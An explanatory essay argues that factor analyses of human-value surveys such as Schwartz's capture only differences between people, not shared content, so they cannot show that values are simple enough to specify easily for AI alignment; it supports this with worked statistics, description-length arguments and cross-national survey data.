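# What Factor Analysis of Human Values Can and Cannot Say About Their Complexity

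## The disputed inference and the terms it needs

Factor analysis is a statistical method that summarises many correlated measurements with a few unobserved variables, called factors. Psychologists developed it for test scores and now also apply it to questionnaires about human values, which typically ask people how important wealth, tradition, friendship or adventure is to them. The analysis usually reduces the answers to between two and ten factors. The best-known scheme, by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, organises all the values along two broad dimensions.

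Short lists like these are appealing for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people actually want. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) examines a collection of alignment papers and finds that some draw on Schwartz's theory. It argues that the field has ignored anthropology, where values look far more varied and more closely tied to circumstances.

The disputed inference is that surveys reduce human values to a handful of factors, so human values are simple, so specifying them for an AI should be easier than people feared. Hardly anyone seems to have defended exactly this inference in print. The nearest argument is probably in Zarncke's *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* (2026), which argues from evolution and from experiments with AI models, and uses no survey data.

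Factor analysis describes how people differ, so it leaves out whatever they all share. A short list of factors is therefore compatible with an enormous body of shared values or a tiny one.

### Variance, factors and loadings

A factor analysis starts from a table with one row per person and one column per item. An item is a single question, phrase or statement that people rate. Suppose four people rate how important three things are, from 1 (not at all important) to 6 (extremely important).

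| | Wealth | Authority | Admiration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Ben | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Carla | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Dev | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| *Average* | *4* | *3* | *5* |

The variance of an item measures how widely the answers spread around their average. The four people's ratings of wealth are 2 below, 1 below, 1 above and 2 above the average of 4. The squares of those distances are 4, 1, 1 and 4, and their mean, the variance, is 2.5. The same calculation for admiration gives only 0.5, although admiration is the item these people care about most. The variance between people does not indicate how much they value a thing. If all four had rated wealth one point lower, the average would fall to 3 but the variance would still be 2.5.

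Covariance measures whether two items rise and fall together. To calculate it, we multiply each person's difference from the average on wealth by their difference from the average on authority, then take the mean of the products. Here the covariance is 1.25. It is positive, so people who care more than average about wealth tend to care more than average about authority. Since the size of a covariance depends on the rating scale, researchers usually divide it by the product of the two items' standard deviations (the square roots of their variances). This gives the correlation, which lies between −1 and 1. For wealth and authority it is about 0.65.

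Four people are too few for a factor analysis, so imagine that a thousand people answer the same three items. Wealth and authority correlate at 0.56, wealth and admiration at 0.48, authority and admiration at 0.42. A researcher might suspect that one unobserved variable lies behind all three, perhaps a general concern with status. That variable is the factor. Each person has a score on it, and each item has a loading, a number that expresses how strongly answers to the item follow the factor. With every item rescaled to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, the model is

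*rating = loading × factor score + remainder*,

where the remainder is whatever is peculiar to that person's answer to that item. Loadings of 0.8 for wealth, 0.7 for authority and 0.6 for admiration fit the example exactly, because the model predicts that two items correlate at the product of their loadings: 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. One factor accounts for all three correlations.

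The factor explains only part of the variance. The square of a loading is the share of an item's variance that the factor explains, which makes 0.64, 0.49 and 0.36 here. These add up to 1.49 out of a possible 3, so the researcher reports that the factor "explains 50% of the variance". This means that predicting people's ratings from their factor scores would produce about half the total squared error of guessing each item's average every time. The averages, which reflect whatever the thousand people have in common on these items, are part of neither the 50% explained nor the 50% left over.

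Percentages of this kind are easy to misread as facts about a single person. Borsboom and colleagues (2009), in *The Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology*, illustrate the mistake with height. If genetic differences account for 80% of the variance in height, it does not follow that genes produced 80% of a two-metre man's height. If an epidemic killed everyone else, he would be just as tall, but the 80% figure would be meaningless because there would be no variance left.

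The number of factors does not carry over to individuals either. Borsboom and colleagues recount a simulation in which the psychologist Peter Molenaar and his co-workers gave each artificial person a separate factor structure, with between one and four factors, governing that person's behaviour over time. A single factor was still enough to describe the differences between the people. Borsboom and colleagues criticise Robert McCrae and Paul Costa for taking the five personality factors found in differences between people as evidence about individuals too, such as that extraversion causes a person to go to parties. By contrast, Lee and Ashton (2005), in *Between- and within-person structures of personality*, hold that the way one person fluctuates has no bearing on whether a model of differences between people is a good one.

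A thought experiment from Borsboom and colleagues closely resembles the reply. Two teams of extraterrestrials study cars. One team examines individual cars closely and finds systems for storing fuel, burning it and cooling the car, along with a transmission. The other team studies the whole population of cars and summarizes the differences as sportiness, reliability and luxuriousness. The second list is accurate, and useful to anyone choosing a car. It omits the cooling system because having one does not distinguish a car from the others, so nobody should conclude from the list's three words that a car is a simple machine.

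### Description length

If counting factors is the wrong way to measure how much there is to specify, the usual alternative is description length, also known as Kolmogorov complexity. This is the number of bits in the shortest computer program that outputs a thing, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A multiplication table can fill as many pages as a telephone directory, but a few lines of code can produce the table at any size. No rule generates the names and numbers in the directory, so a program that prints it has to contain more or less the whole directory. The choice of programming language changes the description length by at most a fixed amount. No general method can compute the exact figure, so in practice people argue about rough sizes.

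Conditional description length is the number of bits needed to describe something when something else is already known. Suppose two friends own the same 500-page cookbook, with one recipe to a page. One can tell the other what to make for dinner by sending only a page number, which takes nine bits because nine yes-or-no answers can single out any of 512 pages. A friend without the book would need the full recipe, which takes thousands of bits, and a friend unfamiliar with ovens would need a good deal more.

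Apart from a small correction, the bits needed to describe the shared content and one person's values together equal the bits for the shared content plus the bits for that person's values given the shared content. The second term can be small even when the first is huge. A respondent's scores on a few value factors belong to the second term, because they place the respondent relative to the average for a reader who already knows where the average lies and what words like "tradition" and "authority" mean.

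### The complexity-of-value thesis

*Complexity of value* (Yudkowsky, 2016) is a standard statement of the fear that the inference is supposed to calm. Yudkowsky imagines programmers writing an AI that must do the right things "without further looking at humans". Because the AI can take in no more advice or data from people, it has to be complete when the programmers finish. The thesis is that such an AI's preferences would have to contain a large amount of information, measured by description length, and that an AI built to pursue something simple would not do acceptably right things. The thesis does not cover what Yudkowsky calls "meta" solutions, such as an instruction to find out what people want.

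The LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value* states the claim more bluntly, without the condition about looking at humans. It says that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity and that a few simple rules cannot sum them up. Both texts illustrate the point with the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many cultures seem to value for their own sake, including life, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. Yudkowsky thinks the list would not fit into one page of Python code, partly because many of its terms have no simple definition that separates valuable cases from worthless ones.

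Yudkowsky derives the thesis from three narrower propositions. One of them, *intrinsic complexity*, holds that value consists of many independent facts that no single simple rule generates. He illustrates it with an attempt to explain "worthwhile happiness" to an AI. The AI first proposes filling the universe with tiny learning algorithms that receive high rewards. When corrected, it proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and after another correction, a person living in a simulation. Each correction supplies something that the earlier ones did not imply.

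*Incompressibility* holds that attempts to boil these facts down to one elegant principle, as Jeremy Bentham tried to do with pleasure, will fail. The reason offered for expecting this in advance is a counting argument: short descriptions are so much scarcer than long strings that fewer than 1 in 1,024 strings of 1,000 bytes can shrink even to 990 bytes. (The true share is far smaller, since every bit saved roughly halves the number of descriptions available.)

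*Fragility* concerns what happens when a specification of value is almost complete. An AI with 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte specification might achieve none of the value instead of 95% of it, for instance if the missing part required that somebody be conscious to enjoy the result. The LessWrong Wiki compares this to dialling nine digits of a ten-digit phone number, which does not connect the caller to someone 90% similar to the friend they were calling.

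Yudkowsky also says the thesis would be true if there were no reliable and practicable way to specify an AI's preferences briefly and still get enough of the possible value. The word "practicable" rules out some shortcuts. For example, a very small program might in principle find human values by re-running evolution until something like humanity appeared, but it would need far too much computing power and would create and discard billions of thinking species along the way.

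### Three meanings of "simple"

"Human values are simple" can be a claim about any of three quantities, and the inference slides from one to another.

The number of factors is a count of the main ways in which a particular group of people differ in their answers to a particular set of items. A different group or a different set of items can give a different number.

The number of dimensions in a representation is the number of independent directions a system uses to encode something. A neural network, for example, stores concepts as directions in a space with many thousands of dimensions. If one direction in a language model tracks how good or bad an action is, then goodness is one-dimensional in that model. A commenter on Zarncke's post points out that this implies little about description length. A model probably has only one direction, or very few, for "elephant" too, yet sending an alien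 a single 16-bit number would not tell it what an elephant is. The number is useful only to a receiver that already has the concept.

The number of bits is the description length, which is what the complexity-of-value thesis is about. It can be large when the other two are small, as with the cars. The reverse can also happen. A program of a few lines containing a random-number generator can print a survey table with a thousand almost completely uncorrelated columns. No small set of factors would summarise that table, but its description length is only a few lines of code.

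### Where the reply comes from

No single author appears to have given the reply in full, so it has to be assembled from psychometrics (the theory of psychological measurement), evolutionary psychology and writing on alignment.

The statistical part is the most explicit. Borsboom and colleagues state that research on individual differences would consistently find nothing in a fully homogeneous population, because any remaining differences would be only noise. They discuss intelligence and personality, and never mention values or AI.

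Evolutionary psychologists made a similar point earlier, about genes. Heritability is the share of a trait's variance that comes from genetic differences, and Buss (1984), in *Evolutionary Biology and Personality Psychology*, observes that having two legs has a heritability near zero. Almost all the variation comes from accidents and other environmental causes. Methods that divide up variance therefore cannot reveal what is typical of the species. Factor analysis is a different calculation, but it also works on variation between individuals, so it has the same limit. Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*, go further. They call the characteristics on which people differ genetically "an unrepresentative subset" of human characteristics, and hold that most of the complicated machinery of the mind is common to everyone. The reply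 needs a substantive claim like this about human beings to support the conclusion that the shared part of human values is large, because the statistics show only that a factor analysis would miss the shared part, whatever its size.

The measure of complexity comes from alignment writing. Yudkowsky states the thesis in bits, and the elephant comment distinguishes bits from dimensions, but neither discusses what a survey of values can detect.

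## A constructed population with one factor and a thousand shared answers

The extraterrestrials' three words for cars leave out the cooling system, but nobody can say exactly how much else they leave out. If we invent a population, we can know exactly how much a factor analysis of it leaves out, because we decide how much its members share.

Suppose that everybody in it rates 1,000 statements about what matters in life, on a scale from −2 (strongly against) to +2 (strongly in favour). Person *i* gives statement *j* the rating

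*xᵢⱼ = sⱼ + aⱼtᵢ*.

The first term, *sⱼ*, comes from a key, a list of 1,000 entries that is the same for everyone. Each entry is +1 or −1, and the inventor chooses it by tossing a coin. The number *aⱼ* is 1 for 20 of the statements and 0 for the other 980. The trait *tᵢ* belongs to the person, and is +1 for half the population and −1 for the other half. Four of the statements might look like this:

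| | Statement 1 | Statement 2 | Statement 3 | Statement 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key (*s*) | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Do people differ? (*a*) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Rating if *t* = +1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Rating if *t* = −1 | 0 | −2 | 1 | −1 |

Everyone gives the answer in the key on 980 statements. On the other 20, people with trait +1 answer one point above the key and people with trait −1 answer one point below it.

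### One factor, whatever the key

A factor analysis of these ratings begins with the averages. Because the trait is +1 for one half of the population and −1 for the other, it cancels out, and the average rating of statement *j* is *sⱼ*. Person *i* therefore differs from the average by *aⱼtᵢ*. The covariance of two statements *j* and *k* is then

*mean of (aⱼtᵢ)(aₖtᵢ) = aⱼaₖ × mean of tᵢ² = aⱼaₖ*,

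since *tᵢ²* is 1 for everybody. The covariance matrix is the table of these numbers for every pair of statements. It has a million cells, with a 1 in the 400 cells where both statements vary and a 0 everywhere else. In matrix notation it is *aaᵀ*, the list *a* multiplied by its own transpose. Every row is either a copy of *a* or a row of zeros, so the matrix has rank one, meaning that a single pattern generates all of it. The variances, which lie along the diagonal, add up to 20, and one factor accounts for all 20. The researcher can report a one-factor solution that explains 100% of the variance. (In a sample with slightly more people of one kind than the other, every covariance shrinks by the same proportion and the rank is still one.)

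The key, which disappeared when the researcher subtracted the averages, takes 1,000 bits to write out, one for each coin toss. Some keys contain a pattern that allows a shorter description, but *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) gives a bound under which fewer than one in a million keys of this length fit into 980 bits. Specifying which 20 of the 1,000 statements vary takes about 138 bits, because there are about 3.4 × 10⁴¹ ways to choose them. One bit per person is then enough to give the trait.

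Now suppose the inventor sets every entry of the key to +1 instead of tossing coins. The description "a thousand times +1" takes a couple of dozen bits, most of them to state the number 1,000. The averages change, but people differ from them exactly as before, so the covariance matrix is still *aaᵀ*. A researcher therefore can't distinguish the 1,000-bit key from the short one by anything calculated from that matrix, including the number of factors, the loadings and the percentage of variance explained.

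The researcher could look at the averages, which in this population are the key. *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) notes that a standard confirmatory factor analysis, which tests a factor structure specified beforehand, uses the averages as well as the variances and covariances. If the researcher lets the model fit each average freely, it represents the key as 1,000 separate constants, one per statement, and the number of factors is still one.

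Having the key is not enough to know its description length either. The inventor could make a key from the first 1,000 binary digits of π by writing +1 for each 1 and −1 for each 0. This key would look as irregular as the coin tosses, but a short program can print it. Grünwald and Vitányi use the digits of π as an example of a simple string.

### Leaving the averages in

If subtracting the averages, which statisticians call centring, loses the key, an obvious remedy is to leave them in. *An eigenanalysis of data centering in machine learning* (Honeine, 2014) lists several machine-learning methods that don't centre the data.

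Without centring, the researcher takes the mean product of the raw ratings, which gives the second-moment matrix. For statements *j* and *k* the entry is

*mean of (sⱼ + aⱼtᵢ)(sₖ + aₖtᵢ) = sⱼsₖ + aⱼaₖ*,

because the two terms that contain a single *tᵢ* average out to zero. The matrix is *ssᵀ + aaᵀ*, so it contains the old covariance matrix plus one new component made from the key. The diagonal now adds up to 1,020, of which the key contributes 1,000 and the trait 20. The shared answers, which were absent from the covariance matrix, make up 98% of the sum of squares.

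Kim and You (2023), in *PCA, SVD, and Centering of Data*, study this relationship for principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis that finds the directions in which data spread out most. They show that when the averages are large compared with the spread around them, the first component of uncentred data lies close to the direction of the averages and absorbs their effect. The match is usually approximate. When they did not centre a well-known set of measurements of 150 iris flowers, the resulting map was similar to the correct one but not identical. *Capturing the Denoising Effect of PCA via Compression Ratio* (2022) points out that if the first component lies exactly along the averages, centring deletes it and moves every later component up one place.

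The invented population comes very close to the special case. If the key has +1 for ten of the 20 varying statements and −1 for the other ten, the two components are exactly the key and the trait, and they account for 1,000 and 20 units of the sum of squares. If the whole key is +1, the key and the trait overlap a little, and the split becomes about 1,000.4 to 19.6. The first component's share rises only from 98.0% to 98.1%, and this change depends on how the key lines up with the 20 varying statements. The coin-toss key and the constant key each add one dimension, although the first takes 1,000 bits to write down and the second takes a couple of dozen.

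So leaving the averages in shows that there is something shared, and even that it dwarfs the differences, but the number of dimensions still does not measure how much there is to describe. One dimension in a space of 1,000 statements is a direction, and specifying a direction takes 1,000 numbers. Those numbers can follow a simple rule or none at all. (Correlating people with one another, instead of statements, is a different calculation again.)

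### How many bits one person takes

The chain rule for description length puts the shared part and the personal part into one sum. Write *K(x)* for the description length of *x* and *K(x | s)* for its conditional description length given *s*. For a person with value profile *xᵢ*,

*K(xᵢ) ≤ K(s) + K(xᵢ | s) + a small term*.

This holds because a program that prints the key can be joined to one that turns the key into the person's ratings. The combined program prints the ratings, so the shortest program that prints them cannot be longer than this one. The small term is the length of the instructions that join the two.

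The bits for the key and the profile together equal the sum of the two parts, apart from a small correction. Grünwald and Vitányi show that this correction is a constant if the second program receives the shortest description of the key, but can grow with the logarithm of the lengths involved if the program receives only the key itself. For strings of about 1,000 bits, that means roughly ten bits.

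With the random key, *K(s)* is about 1,000 bits. Given the key, a person's ratings take 138 bits for the list of varying statements and one for the trait, so the total is about 1,139 bits. The key and the list are the same for everyone, so about 1,138 of those bits are shared and one is personal. With the constant key, the total is about 160 bits.

In this population, the upper limit given by the inequality is nearly exact, because one completed questionnaire is enough to work out the key, the list of varying statements and the respondent's trait. A rating of 1 or −1 is the key's own answer. The statements rated 2, 0 or −2 are the ones on which people vary. Any 2 or −2 reveals the respondent's trait, which then determines the key's answers to the statements rated 0. (This fails only if all 20 varying statements are rated 0, which is very unlikely with a random key.) One respondent's answers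 therefore contain all 1,139 bits, although it takes a second respondent to find out which of them are shared.

A factor analysis of a thousand respondents yields much less because it measures something different. Information theory has two standard ways to count bits. Entropy, which Claude Shannon introduced in 1948, measures how uncertain someone is about which message will come from a source whose probabilities they know. Description length is the number of bits needed to write down one particular message. Grünwald and Vitányi illustrate the difference with a source that can send only two messages. Its entropy is at most one bit, but each message can be arbitrarily complex. The invented population is such a source because it contains only two value profiles. Learning which profile a stranger has provides one bit of information, while writing down either profile takes 1,139 bits.

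They also prove a limit on how far the two counts can differ. The average description length of the messages is at least the entropy, and exceeds it by at most the description length of the probability distribution, plus a constant. Here the entropy is one bit and the average description length is 1,139 bits. The other 1,138 bits describe the distribution, because specifying it requires writing out both profiles, including the key. If everybody in a population has the same profile, the entropy is zero and the whole description length comes from the distribution. According to Borsboom and his colleagues, research on individual differences would find nothing in such a homogeneous population.

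*Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) restates the chain rule and uses it to define the overlap between two things as the sum of their separate description lengths minus the description length of the pair. For two people with opposite traits in the population with the random key, each profile takes about 1,139 bits. The pair also takes about 1,139 bits, because a short fixed instruction turns one profile into the other, so the overlap is about 1,139 bits. With the constant key, the overlap is about 160 bits. The overlap does depend on how much content the two people share, but it can't replace a survey statistic because nobody can compute description lengths in general.

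### What a number of factors does limit

If a population has few factors, that limits the personal term in the chain rule. Someone who already has the averages and the loadings can describe a person by giving that person's factor scores. Ten scores, each accurate to one part in a thousand, take about 100 bits, which saves space when describing many people from the same population. The number of factors does not affect how many bits are needed for the averages, or for the knowledge required to understand the statements. For example, someone who read all 1,139 bits would know that people favour statement 412, but not what it means.

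The limit also applies only to the statements in the questionnaire. If a researcher gave the same respondents only the 980 unvarying statements, they would find no factors. If the researcher then added 100 new statements in ten groups of ten, with a separate trait governing each group, they would find ten factors.

Finally, factor scores describe a person only as far as the factors explain the ratings, and the unexplained variance is a poor guide to how many more bits a full description needs. Suppose respondents use a slider instead of whole numbers, and each person has a private quirk on every statement, set by a coin toss, that moves the slider up or down by 0.01. The quirks add a variance of 0.0001 per statement, or 0.1 in total, and the single factor still explains 99.5% of the variance. But describing a person exactly now takes 1,001 bits, one for the factor and 1,000 for the quirks.

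Those 1,000 bits can be ignored if they are random errors in marking the answers, but if they are real preferences, even small ones may decide a close choice. The percentage of variance explained doesn't show which they are, and it also depends on how the items are scaled. Researchers commonly rescale every item to a variance of 1 before the analysis. Here, that would make the small differences on the 980 nearly unanimous statements count as much as the real disagreements on the other 20, and the same factor would then explain only 2% of the variance.

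Value surveys are further from a complete description than one would think from the 99.5% figure. If ratings and factor scores are both normally distributed, a factor that explains half of an item's variance shortens the description of each answer by only half a bit on average. A factor that explains 99% shortens it by about 3.3 bits.

### Many factors and almost nothing shared

The mismatch between factors and bits can also go in the opposite direction. In another invented population, each person has 200 independent traits, each +1 or −1 with equal odds. The questionnaire has 1,000 statements in 200 blocks of five, one for each trait, and each person answers all five statements in a block with their value for that trait.

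The average rating of every statement is zero. The covariance of two statements is 1 if they are in the same block and 0 otherwise. The covariance matrix has rank 200, so fewer than 200 factors cannot reproduce it, and each factor explains 0.5% of the variance. A psychologist who found this structure in real data would probably conclude that human values are very complicated.

The people in this population are still much simpler to describe. They share only the rule about blocks of five, which takes a few dozen bits to state, and each person takes another 200 bits to describe.

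| Population | Factors | Shared bits | Further bits per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random key | 1 | about 1,138 | 1 |
| Constant key | 1 | about 160 | 1 |
| 200 independent traits | 200 | a few dozen | 200 |

Describing a person from the 200-factor population takes fewer than 300 bits in total, about a quarter of what it takes to describe a person from the one-factor population with the random key. Two strangers from the 200-factor population share almost nothing except the block rule, so their overlap is also a few dozen bits.

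### Statements on which everyone agrees

So far the 980 unanimous statements have stayed in the data and contributed zeros to the covariance matrix. In practice, researchers would usually have to remove them, because most factor analyses start from correlations. A correlation is a covariance divided by the two standard deviations, and a statement that everyone rates the same has a standard deviation of zero. Its correlations are therefore zero divided by zero, which is undefined. In the invented population, removing these statements leaves 20, all perfectly correlated with one another, and the analysis no longer includes the averages of the other 980.

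Questionnaire designers deliberately remove such items, usually long before anyone publishes a factor analysis. In their current guidelines, *Psychological, psychiatric, and behavioral sciences measurement scales*, Stefana, Damiani and colleagues (2025) recommend removing items that make a scale less reliable or less able to distinguish between respondents. They also warn designers to weigh better statistics against the loss of meaningful content.

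Two questionnaires for parents show how this works. *The development of a parental attachment recognition scale for mothers* applies a standard textbook's rule that between 20% and 80% of respondents should endorse an item. A statement about their child that 95% of mothers rated "always true" would fall outside that range. *Initial Development of the Early Intensive Behavioral Intervention Parental Self-Efficacy Scale* follows another textbook, in which an item is a candidate for deletion if its average is near the end of the scale or its variance is low. But parents rated all the items highly, and the developers thought a high average might be appropriate because the scale was meant to find out where parents struggle.

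The practice is legitimate. *Measuring Constructs* (Hoyle, Borsboom and Tay, 2025) describes measurement in social psychology as a way to differentiate people, objects or situations, and an item that everyone answers identically cannot differentiate people. But the practice affects the disputed inference because it makes a finished questionnaire a biased sample of what people care about. Its designers tend to have discarded the things everyone agrees on, and a reader cannot recover them even from the published averages. How much agreement remains in a real survey depends on how its designers chose the items, and Schwartz's value surveys are a good test.

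### A factor score is a position in a population

*What is causal about individual differences?* (Borsboom, 2015) argues that a person's score on a latent variable, meaning an unobserved variable such as a factor, shows only where they stand relative to the rest of the population. In its example, John scores 1 on the general intelligence factor, which has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the scores follow a normal distribution, this means only that 84% of the population score lower than John. The number of questions he answered correctly, by contrast, doesn't depend on how anyone else did.

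John's score would therefore fall from 1 to 0 if he became less intelligent, or if he stayed the same and everyone else became intelligent enough to raise the population average by one standard deviation. The model does not distinguish between these cases. If everyone else died, John's score would become meaningless, as would the 80% figure for the genetics of height.

The same thing can happen in the invented population. Suppose everyone with trait −1 emigrates. The people who stay have the same values as before, and each still takes about 1,139 bits to describe. But now they all agree on all 1,000 statements, so the covariance matrix contains only zeros and there is no factor. What used to be a personal trait is now part of the shared content. Whether something counts as a trait or as shared content depends on who is in the population, which is one more reason not to treat a list of factors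 as an inventory of what a person values.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden make a related point by imagining Albert Einstein taking an intelligence test that asks him to continue the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He holds the numbers in working memory, recalls how to add, tries a few rules, realises that each number is the sum of the previous two, and writes 13. General intelligence is not one of these steps. It is a concept for explaining why some people get more of these questions right than others, and a model of such differences doesn't describe how any one person produces an answer. Einstein needs working memory and knowledge of addition to answer the question, but to the extent that all the test-takers have them, they do not appear in the factor.

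Arthur Jensen, one of the best-known defenders of the general intelligence factor, agreed in at least one passage. Borsboom and colleagues quote him in *The Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology* as writing that mental performance presumably involves "many complex design features of the brain", and that neither general intelligence nor any other psychometric factor is about those features. They also point out that he was inconsistent, since in interviews he called a person's general intelligence a cause of their later success at work.

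Some variables do work the same way within one person as between people. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden give height as an example: putting Einstein in platform shoes has the same effect on which shelf he can reach as replacing him with a taller man. They think mood, arousal or anxiety might also work this way, but that researchers would have to measure the same people repeatedly to find out.

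Philosophers have a version of this dispute about causes. Borsboom's 2015 article replies to Weinberger, who had argued that if differences in a latent variable cause differences in test scores, then changing the variable in at least one person must change that person's score. Borsboom concedes that the conclusion is plausible but denies that it follows, because a person's position can also change when everyone else changes. He does not much like the purely relative reading, because research such as the search for genes for intelligence makes little sense under it.

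The reply to the disputed inference holds whoever is right. In the invented population, the trait is a cause inside each person, as Weinberger requires, because switching someone's trait from −1 to +1 raises their ratings of 20 statements by two points each. The covariance matrix is still *aaᵀ*, and it still does not contain the key.

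## Agreement and difference in Schwartz's value surveys

Schwartz's questionnaires are a good place to look for shared answers in real data, because their designers did not choose items for how well they tell people apart. According to *Value Hierarchies across Cultures* (Schwartz and Bardi, 2001), the researchers collected values from earlier studies, from surveys in Africa, East Asia and the West, and from the texts of the major religions. They sorted these values by the goal each one expresses and picked items that covered every goal with little repetition. They did not select values by how important people considered them, so values that people agree about had a fair chance of being included.

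The original instrument, the Schwartz Value Survey, lists 56 values (57 in a later version), each with a short explanation in brackets. Respondents rate every value as a guiding principle in their own life, from 7 ("of supreme importance") through 0 (not important) to −1 ("opposed to my principles"). The scale has seven grades of importance and only one of opposition because people rarely reject anything on the list. A later instrument, the Portrait Values Questionnaire, describes people, such as someone who wants to be rich, and respondents rate how much each person is like them. This scale is also lopsided, with four grades of likeness and two of unlikeness. Both instruments assume that hardly anyone opposes values such as honesty, and they mainly measure how much more one good thing matters than another.

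### Ten value types on a circle

Schwartz groups the values into ten types. The table gives some of the items in each type, the average rating across 13 nations in Schwartz and Bardi's data, and the standard deviation of the national averages.

| Value type | Some of its items | Average rating | Standard deviation between nations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | honest, loyal, helpful, forgiving | 4.72 | 0.27 |
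| Self-direction | freedom, creativity, choosing own goals | 4.42 | 0.27 |
| Universalism | equality, social justice, protecting the environment | 4.42 | 0.18 |
| Security | family security, social order | 4.38 | 0.42 |
| Conformity | politeness, obedient, honouring parents and elders | 4.19 | 0.47 |
| Achievement | successful, ambitious | 3.85 | 0.39 |
| Hedonism | pleasure, enjoying life | 3.73 | 0.52 |
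| Stimulation | daring, an exciting life | 3.08 | 0.39 |
| Tradition | devout, humble, respect for tradition | 2.85 | 0.55 |
| Power | wealth, authority, social power | 2.35 | 0.41 |

To see how the types are related, researchers place the individual values on a flat map so that values whose ratings rise and fall together are close to each other. The types form a circle. *Operationalizing the Theory of Human Values* (Saris, Knoppen and Schwartz, 2013) describes the two axes that cross it, which are the broad dimensions Schwartz's theory is best known for. One runs from openness to change (self-direction, stimulation and hedonism) to conservation (security, conformity and tradition). The other runs from self-enhancement (power and achievement) to self-transcendence (universalism and benevolence).

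The circle does not show how important people consider each value, because it is based on correlations. Self-direction and security are at opposite ends of an axis, yet their average importance ratings are almost the same, at 4.42 and 4.38. The averages for self-direction and its neighbour, stimulation, differ by 1.34 points.

Researchers also decide how many values to count on the circle. Schwartz and a colleague distinguished seven in the 1980s, and Schwartz settled on ten in 1992, when he also wrote that "our theory-based partitioning of the space is arbitrary". *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) quotes this remark and divides the same circle into 19. Saris and his co-authors argue for 15, using the 40-item version of the portrait questionnaire. The 21-item version in the European Social Survey separates only seven of the original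 ten. Schwartz often compares the circle with the colour circle, where one shade runs into the next. The count of ten is therefore not evidence that human values are simple, since it depends on how finely researchers divide the circle.

The finer divisions are useful. Security covers both a person's own safety and the stability of society. In a study in Italy, Spain and Germany that Schwartz and colleagues describe, concern for the stability of society strongly predicted the belief that immigration has bad consequences, while concern for personal safety did not predict it at all. A single security score would have hidden this difference. The 19 values also replicate fairly well outside Europe. Schwartz and Cieciuch (2022) gave a 57-item portrait questionnaire to 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups and could measure 15 of the 19 values reliably in the vast majority of groups. Across the groups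 as a whole, the values fell around the circle in exactly the predicted order.

The ten scores leave out eleven of the original 56 values because their meaning did not seem equivalent across cultures. The omitted values include true friendship, mature love, meaning in life, self-respect and health. Friendship is left out even though it is on Frankena's list of things that people value for their own sake. The researchers judged a value's meaning by where it fell on the map in each country, that is, by which other values the same people rated highly, rather than by asking people what, say, friendship meant to them.

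Schwartz and Bardi used a similar test to check whether the list was complete. Researchers in 18 countries each added as many as six local values, and all the added values correlated with the types the theory would have assigned them to. This is good evidence that the list does not omit a major way in which people differ, but weaker evidence that it covers everything people care about, because a value that everyone rated the same would not correlate with anything.

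### One ranking in most countries

Schwartz and Bardi found far more agreement in the averages than the research on differences had led them to expect. Their main data came from representative or nearly representative samples in 13 nations, although some covered only part of the population, such as factory workers in Shanghai or employed white people in one South African town. They compared these samples with about 14,000 schoolteachers in 56 nations and about 19,000 students in 54. Benevolence ranked first and power last in all three sets, with self-direction and universalism directly after benevolence.

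They then correlated each nation's ten averages with the averages of all the other nations in its set. The mean correlation was .92 for the 13 nations, .90 for the teachers and .91 for the students. Among the 13, Chile had the lowest correlation at .80 and the white South Africans the highest at .97.

The clearest exceptions came from Africa. In every black African sample the average respondent rated conformity above all other types and gave unusually little weight to self-direction. Students in Fiji and the Philippines did the same. The correlation with the common ranking was .57 for Ugandan students, .62 for Fijian students and .69 for Filipino students. The African nations' rankings correlated with one another at .92 for teachers and .94 for students, so these nations seem to share a different ranking. Poor data may explain part of the difference from the common ranking, since in six samples,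 from Fiji, Namibia, Nigeria, Thailand and Uganda, the answers did not separate several of the ten types.

Schwartz and Bardi suggest that the common ranking reflects what a society needs from its members. It most needs cooperation within families and other close groups, then people who are willing to work and solve problems, and it has to leave individuals some room to satisfy their own desires. Benevolence serves the first need. Self-direction makes people inventive and satisfies them without hurting others, whereas the pursuit of power often causes harm. For the African samples, they point to households that averaged more than ten people, where living together may require strict rules and leave little privacy. They call these explanations tentative, and it is easier to explain a ranking after seeing it than to predict it.

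Schwartz and Bardi tested whether the ranking depends on which words the researchers chose. They randomly split the items of each type into two halves and compared the rankings that the halves produced. Over 20 such splits, the average correlation was .82 after a correction for the shorter questionnaire. They conclude that the ranking is probably independent of the particular items, which goes a little beyond the evidence. If two equally good sets of items correlate at .82, each should correlate at about .91 (the square root of .82) with a ranking based on every item one might have used. This is close to the typical correlation between one nation and the rest, so changing the items could alter the ranking about as much as changing the nation.

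People might also say that benevolence matters more to them than it does. Schwartz and Bardi answer that value ratings predict behaviour, including voting, cooperation and choice of occupation, and that people who want to look good do not consistently give higher ratings to the values that rank highest. But both findings are about differences between people, so they would be the same if everyone exaggerated the importance of honesty by one point.

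### What a comparison of nations leaves out

Psychologists who study national cultures often factor-analyse national averages. Smith and Bond (2019), in *Cultures and Persons*, describe how researchers in three classic studies, including Schwartz's, averaged each item within each nation and then looked for factors in those averages. The analysis first subtracts each item's average across nations, which removes the ranking of values that the nations share.

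The table above is enough to estimate how much disappears. The ten average ratings have a variance of 0.563 around their own mean of 3.8. That is the common profile. Squaring the standard deviations in the last column gives the variance between nations for each type, and the mean of the ten results is 0.162. The common profile's share of the variation is then

*0.563 / (0.563 + 0.162) ≈ 78%*.

The same calculation gives about 75% for the teachers and for the students. A factor analysis of the 13 nations' averages on the ten types would describe only the remaining 22%.

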